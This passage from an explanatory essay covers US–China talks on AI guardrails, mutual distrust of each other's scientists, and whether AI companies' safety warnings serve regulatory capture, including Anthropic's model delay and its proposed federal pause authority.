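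Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account adds little detail. Neither side announced that it would delay or restrict a model. The lectures in Toronto probably had little effect on the talks, because Xi had been talking about human control since July and the two governments had planned to discuss AI in September.

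China and the United States also each have a reason to ignore the other's experts. China's *Global Times* described Anthropic's plea for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic, while Trump dismissed talk of AI doom to protect the American lead. A warning from a scientist in a competing country can look like an attempt to win the race. Joint statements by scientists from both countries avoid some of this suspicion, though officials can still ignore them.

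### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics think AI companies publicise the dangers to get rules that favour them. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government license powerful models. Later that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying in a way that would leave a few companies in control of AI. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

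This is economically plausible. Suppose every new model needed a safety review costing $20 million. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 50% for a start-up with $40 million. Warnings that a model is dangerously powerful also help to sell it.

However, many of the people giving warnings don't sell AI. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton quit Google before he began warning the public. Safety rules such as California's mostly apply to large developers, so the start-up in the example would usually be exempt. Companies also often resist rules that would bind them. Some in the industry wanted the government's testing window cut to 14 days, and OpenAI said it didn't want the approval process for GPT-5.6 to become standard.

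Amodei's latest proposals would be an expensive way for Anthropic to capture a regulator. On 30 November he said that Anthropic was delaying a model for six weeks to improve its safeguards, and might delay it further in January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he also suggested a law that would let a federal centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, decide when companies must pause training. The law would give government experts a real veto for the first time. It would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, although a company that had already slowed down would lose less from a pause than one that hadn't.

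The critics are probably right that companies prefer the rules that hurt them least. That is a good reason to keep companies from writing the details, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Democrats, who won the House of Representatives in November, have promised to make AI regulation a priority. If Congress takes up Amodei's idea, a good test of his sincerity will be whether Anthropic still supports the bill once it is clear that the centre could stop Claude while a competitor's model stays on sale.
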